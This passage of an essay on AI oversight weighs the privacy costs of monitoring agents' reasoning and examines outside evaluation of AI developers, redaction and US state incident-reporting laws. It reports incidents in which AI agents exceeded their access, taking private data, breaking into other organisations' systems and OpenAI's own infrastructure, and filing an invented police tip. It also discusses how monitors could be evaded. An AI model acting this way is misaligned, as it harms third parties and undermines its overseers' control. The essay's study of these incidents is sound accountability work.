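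In this analysis, scanning is only a prima facie violation, meaning that it appears to be one until the reasons for it have been examined. Contextual integrity favours existing norms, but an existing norm may protect something harmful, so the next step is to consider whose interests the new flow of information affects, which values are at stake and whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting. A child-protection group could accept the whole analysis and still argue that finding abused children justifies a new norm. The theory does not settle whether scanning is acceptable, but it does rule out deciding the question simply by where the computer is.

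The same text from an agent can raise different privacy concerns depending on who receives it and on what terms, even when the monitor does the same thing each time. Suppose a clinic's agent writes in its reasoning that a patient wants an earlier appointment because of a relapse into drug use. If an automated monitor reads this to check that the agent is not altering other patients' records, it resembles a supervisor checking a receptionist's work, which most patients would expect. If a reviewer at the developer reads it because of a false alarm, the patient might reasonably object, since the developer has no part in the treatment. If the developer passes the text to the police, the developer has used information from a medical setting against the person who provided it.

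The supervisor comparison is limited because people have had generations to form expectations about receptionists but almost no time to form any about agents. A theory that starts from existing norms therefore has fewer to draw on for agents. A developer could also create the norm it wants by monitoring everything before anyone has thought to object.

### From a flag to a police report

AI companies already use what people write to chatbots for several purposes beyond answering them. Anthropic, for example, searched old transcripts for biological-weapons content. A less intrusive example is Clio, an Anthropic system described by Tamkin and colleagues in 2024. It uses a model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts the groups without the individual chats. This helps the company learn what people use its models for and spot coordinated abuse. Clio shows that a developer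 can limit what analysts see even when the system reads everything, but it would be little help in working out whether a particular agent had misbehaved.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI explained when it refers cases to law enforcement. When its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. The team can ban the account, and if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer the case to law enforcement. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

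Three weeks later, OpenAI announced an exception. If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. The exception is easy to defend, but it moved a boundary that OpenAI had justified on privacy grounds.

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI's automated review had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company banned the account but did not report it, because its policy required a credible and imminent plan before reporting and it saw none. It contacted the police after the attack.

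Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives and demanded an explanation. Within weeks the company had made its criteria for referrals more flexible and set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the first was banned. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

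It is hard to argue that OpenAI should have kept its old threshold after eight deaths, and the employees who wanted to report the account may well have been right given what they knew. But the case is a poor guide to where the threshold should be, because everyone knows about this account only through what its owner did. The public argument was mostly about the report OpenAI failed to make. Judging a looser rule also requires knowing how many people wrote similar things and harmed nobody, including novelists, frightened teenagers and people describing their own nightmares. Police visits can do such people serious harm, and some would stop asking for help if they expected one.

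The sequence fits the modest version of the slippery-slope argument. OpenAI built a system to enforce its usage rules, then began referring some of what it found to the police. It later added a group of cases it had at first excluded, and then lowered the threshold for referring others. No step was secret, and each had a serious reason. None required better detection, because the company was already reading the conversations.

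A company may also lose control over what happens to its records. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 the court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. That order ended in September. OpenAI objected on its users' behalf to handing over chats, but in November a judge told it to give the publishers 20 million of them with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the decision in January 2026. A developer that stores agents' reasoning for safety reviews should expect that somebody will eventually ask a court for it for reasons unrelated to safety.

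### Agents in the laboratory and agents that work for the public

Much of the case for reading everything is based on agents inside AI companies, such as those in OpenAI's July tests. An agent trying to solve an invented hacking task has no customer, and its reasoning may not mention any real person. A developer can search that text for anything, and widen the search whenever it learns of a new danger, with almost no loss of privacy for anyone.

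There are exceptions even there. The July agents took private data from Hugging Face, so the records of the incident may contain information about people who had no connection with the tests. OpenAI also monitors most of its employees' use of coding agents. Those records could show who makes many mistakes, who is looking for another job or who has asked an agent to help draft a complaint about the company. There is no public evidence that OpenAI uses the records to look for such things. But an employer that wants its staff to trust the monitoring should rule this out in writing, because a manager's request for one employee's records is a small extension that sounds reasonable and is hard to refuse later.

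Monitoring needs tighter limits when agents work for the public, but Parliament's demand for suspicion before a search does not fit this case well. The developer is usually checking the agent, which can go wrong whoever its customer is. If the developer monitored only the agents of customers it suspected, it would miss an agent that deletes an innocent customer's files. It can instead decide how closely to monitor each agent by what that agent is able to do. It would monitor an agent with access to a company's payments closely and one that suggests recipes very little, without singling out any customer.

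Removing personal details before the monitor reads the text would help in some cases. Software could replace each name and account number with a label. The monitor would then read that customer A asked for a payment to supplier B and the agent paid supplier C, which is enough to detect the mistake without identifying anyone. But labels fail when the personal details are themselves the evidence. If two patients are called Anna Schmidt and the agent sends a medical letter to the wrong one, the monitor may need their dates of birth to detect the error. Labels also do little to protect someone who can be identified from their story alone.

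The most useful limit is on what the developer does after a flag. If a monitor meant to check the agent finds something about the customer, the developer could disregard that information unless it would meet the same threshold as a threat typed directly into a chatbot. Without such a rule, people who use agents would be watched more closely than people who only chat, because agents write more down. The rule will sometimes be hard to apply, since an agent may be doing harm on its customer's instructions. In that case the developer has good reason to stop the job and perhaps to close the account, but it can do both without searching the rest of the customer's records.

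## Who checks the scanner

Customers cannot see a monitor's instructions or what the developer's staff do with its flags, so they have to trust a developer that promises to disregard what the monitor learns about them. Apple asked for similar trust in 2021, when it planned to search people's photos for pictures on a list they could not read. Cryptographers have since worked out in some detail how outsiders could check such a list. Arrangements for checking AI monitors are newer and depend much more on the developer's consent.

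### Why nobody could publish the list

Nobody could publish the listed pictures, because possessing them is a crime in many countries. Publishing their codes would help offenders, who could check a whole collection at home and share only the pictures that did not match. Caudill (2021) explains that services keep these lists secret so that criminals cannot find out which images the scanner looks for and which ones the National Center has not yet catalogued. Many services are also secretive about their methods. Dropbox, for example, refuses to reveal anything meaningful about how it scans customers' files.

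This secrecy also prevents innocent users from checking the list. Abelson and colleagues object that client-side scanning searches people's data in ways they can neither predict nor audit. A service can't simply let users ask whether a particular picture is on the list, because the answer would help an offender decide what to share as well as help a protester who fears that a government has added a photo of a demonstration.

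### What the proposed checks would prove

Apple planned to let an outside auditor check how it had built the list. Each child-safety organisation would give the auditor a statement identifying the database it had sent to Apple. Apple would then prove to the auditor, on its own premises, that it had kept only the codes submitted by two organisations under different governments, and had not otherwise added, removed or changed any. The auditor would not need to see any pictures or the original codes. The fingerprint of the finished list should match the one Apple published and the one in each phone's settings.

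A successful audit would be strong evidence that Apple had not tampered with the list. It would not show that the pictures were of abuse, because the auditor would take the organisations' submissions as given. Users would also need security researchers to confirm that the phone calculated the fingerprint correctly and compared photos only with the list. Apple invited such inspection, and a programmer quickly extracted NeuralHash, which suggests that outsiders could do some of it. But few people have the skill, and they would have to repeat the work after every update.

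*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes cryptographic checks that any member of the public could use. One lets users verify that outside groups have approved the list. Their approval would be most convincing if the groups had different interests, such as a child-protection body and a press-freedom organisation. But a press-freedom organisation usually can't lawfully look at the pictures, so it would have to base its approval on something else.

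Another of their protocols lets the service prove that a lawful picture is not on the list without revealing what is. A newspaper could ask for such a proof about a well-known protest photo. The proof shows that the photo's code is absent, so the service should also be unable to give it if the list contains an abuse image that an attacker has altered to share that code. However, somebody has to think of the right picture to ask about, and a slightly different copy may have a different code. The service must also choose which requests to answer, or offenders could use the proofs to find out which of their images are on the list.

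The remaining protocol eventually notifies users whose pictures the system wrongly matched. The notice comes too late to prevent the exposure, but it gives people a chance to complain. The Irish police kept data on people they had cleared, and such a notice could have prompted those people to ask for the data to be deleted.

Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical and compatible with existing designs, but accept that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software. Jain and colleagues built hidden face recognition into a hash. Approving the list would not reveal it, nor would proving that a protest photo was not on the list. Notices of false matches might reveal it, if the target learned that dozens of holiday photos had matched.

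In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require a service to use a detection tool only if Ofcom, or a body it appoints, has accredited the tool as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. A government minister approves and publishes those standards after taking Ofcom's advice. In December 2024, Ofcom consulted on assessing tools through audits of the developer's evidence and independent performance tests. Independent tests would be especially useful because few detectors have published error rates. Before ordering a service to use a tool, Ofcom must also obtain a report from a skilled person.

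Accreditation could settle how many errors are acceptable, which the scientists and the Canadian Centre argued over. It provides much less information about what a tool will search for after it has passed, because child-protection bodies keep adding new codes to their lists. A tool that matches pictures very accurately will match a wrongly listed picture just as accurately.

### When the developer writes the rules

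Apple would have depended on outside organisations to compile its list and receive its reports. The developer of an AI agent usually writes the monitor's instructions, runs the monitor, reads the flags and decides whether to tell anyone. It also has a commercial interest in the result, since a serious flag can delay a product.

An AI monitor is easier to inspect than a client-side scanner in one respect, because its instructions are legal to possess. An outsider who agrees to keep them confidential can read them in full, run the monitor again on old records and count its mistakes. Publishing the exact instructions would be riskier, because future models may learn from them what the monitor looks for. But a developer could publish the monitor's error rates and the kinds of misconduct it searches for without revealing the wording.

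A company can miss incidents when it searches its own records, as Anthropic did. In July 2026 it reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company itself found the missing set in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The set included a fourth incident, from January.

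Anthropic's August risk report also disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses it among disclosures that Anthropic did not have to make. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the case, but outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases other developers have not disclosed.

METR reviewed the same report's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"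 and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion therefore offers less reassurance as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside access, because someone reading only the public version would have trusted the monitors too much. However, the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's written report, so they could question its reasoning but not look for incidents it had left out.

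Outsiders can learn more by testing a monitor directly. METR's *Updates* records a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found gaps. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### Who may look, redact and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR staff much closer access. Six METR employees have company equipment, space in the office and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to examine the private evidence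 and publish their reasoned conclusions.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares both arrangements with the August investigation of the Hugging Face attack and METR's October review.

| Assessment | What assessors may see | What the company may redact | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
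| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August | Over 1,000 full transcripts and the message board, within set dates | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | The investigators published their own report after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part of the review | Anthropic could veto publication but did not |
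| Six METR staff at Anthropic, from October | Much of what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Material in agreed sensitive categories, as judged by Anthropic | METR, with no Anthropic veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | Material within each assessor's agreed scope | Confidential information | The assessors, but OpenAI can request a delay |

Even without a veto, the power to redact can greatly limit what readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out. But much of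 the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

METR's terms allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. This right is valuable because a heavily redacted report could otherwise look complete. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that assessment, which sounds broader than the agreed categories that EconoTimes reports for the embedded team.

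Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the August investigation, thinks outside judgment cannot replace public evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but an AI assessor has to decide what the evidence means. Other researchers can't improve on that judgment if they can't see the evidence.

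This seems right, but it doesn't require companies to publish everything. Developers have less reason to withhold a monitor's error rates than their training methods. Details of how Anthropic trains its models could help a competitor, but a monitor's false-alarm rate would be of little use in building a stronger model. Examples of what a monitor missed are harder to publish safely, because they could help someone evade it.

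The August investigation shows how access can grow during an inquiry. OpenAI first planned for two days on site. Wijk and colleagues then questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, and the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. It shared more transcripts and let them run experiments. They took no payment, though they estimate they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their private report contained over 100 excerpts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and had them paraphrase others.

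OpenAI also chose what the investigators could examine. They did not study the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and their remit did not include confirming the company's account. Most of what is known about how staff responded to earlier warnings therefore still comes from OpenAI. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane-crash inquiry that starts after the wreckage is gone and allows only days to read thousands of pages of logs. The objection to the narrow scope is persuasive, although the investigators obtained enough records to establish much of what the agents had done.

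### Independence without authority

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants.

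METR has still criticised Anthropic publicly. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

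Still, nobody outside can tell how much more critical the reports would have been if METR did not need to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Money seems to be a smaller problem than access, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and takes no payment from OpenAI for such work.

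Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The working arrangements are similar, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer the objection about authority better than another voluntary agreement.

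Even a fully independent assessor needs tests that others can repeat. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She added that an assessor who examines only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. A change in how that software records an agent's actions could make a monitor perform worse even if neither the model nor the monitor changed.

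### Incidents that came out late

OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode in September, more than ten weeks after its staff had apparently found the posts. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to Nolan, the company considered the episode an example of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed. Nolan also reported that the company said the industry had no standard for reporting such events.

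OpenAI had in effect treated the episode as a research matter, although agents had misused someone else's website. That might be reasonable if they had misbehaved only inside a laboratory, but the owner of an affected site needs to know what happened even if researchers learn nothing new from it. OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting misalignment incidents.

OpenAI also gave different authorities different amounts of information. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when. Nolan reports that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe.

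In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Anthropic failed to detect or report it for two months. The police called the delay "unacceptable", though the tip apparently did little damage because they had marked it as spam. Anthropic described the case in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

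A rule requiring faster disclosure might have made the wiki episode known sooner, assuming OpenAI's staff knew about it in June. But a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so the rule would have done little for the Philadelphia police until Anthropic discovered the tip. The same applies to the January break-in, which Anthropic found in August.

### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report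 such incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like OpenAI's. California's definition of a critical safety incident supports his view. Most of it concerns death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could easily conclude that neither answers posted on a wiki nor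 a false tip marked as spam meets that standard.

California requires a developer's framework to address the danger that models used inside the company will circumvent oversight. But the law doesn't require the developer to monitor its agents' reasoning or messages, and it sets no maximum error rate for monitors. Since the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, a company that does little monitoring may have few incidents to report.

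The Illinois audits could reduce this problem if auditors test monitors on real records and look for incidents the company missed. If the auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own framework, a developer that promises little monitoring could pass easily. UK law requires a minimum standard of accuracy for the message-scanning tools that Ofcom can impose, but none of the three states has set one for agent monitors.
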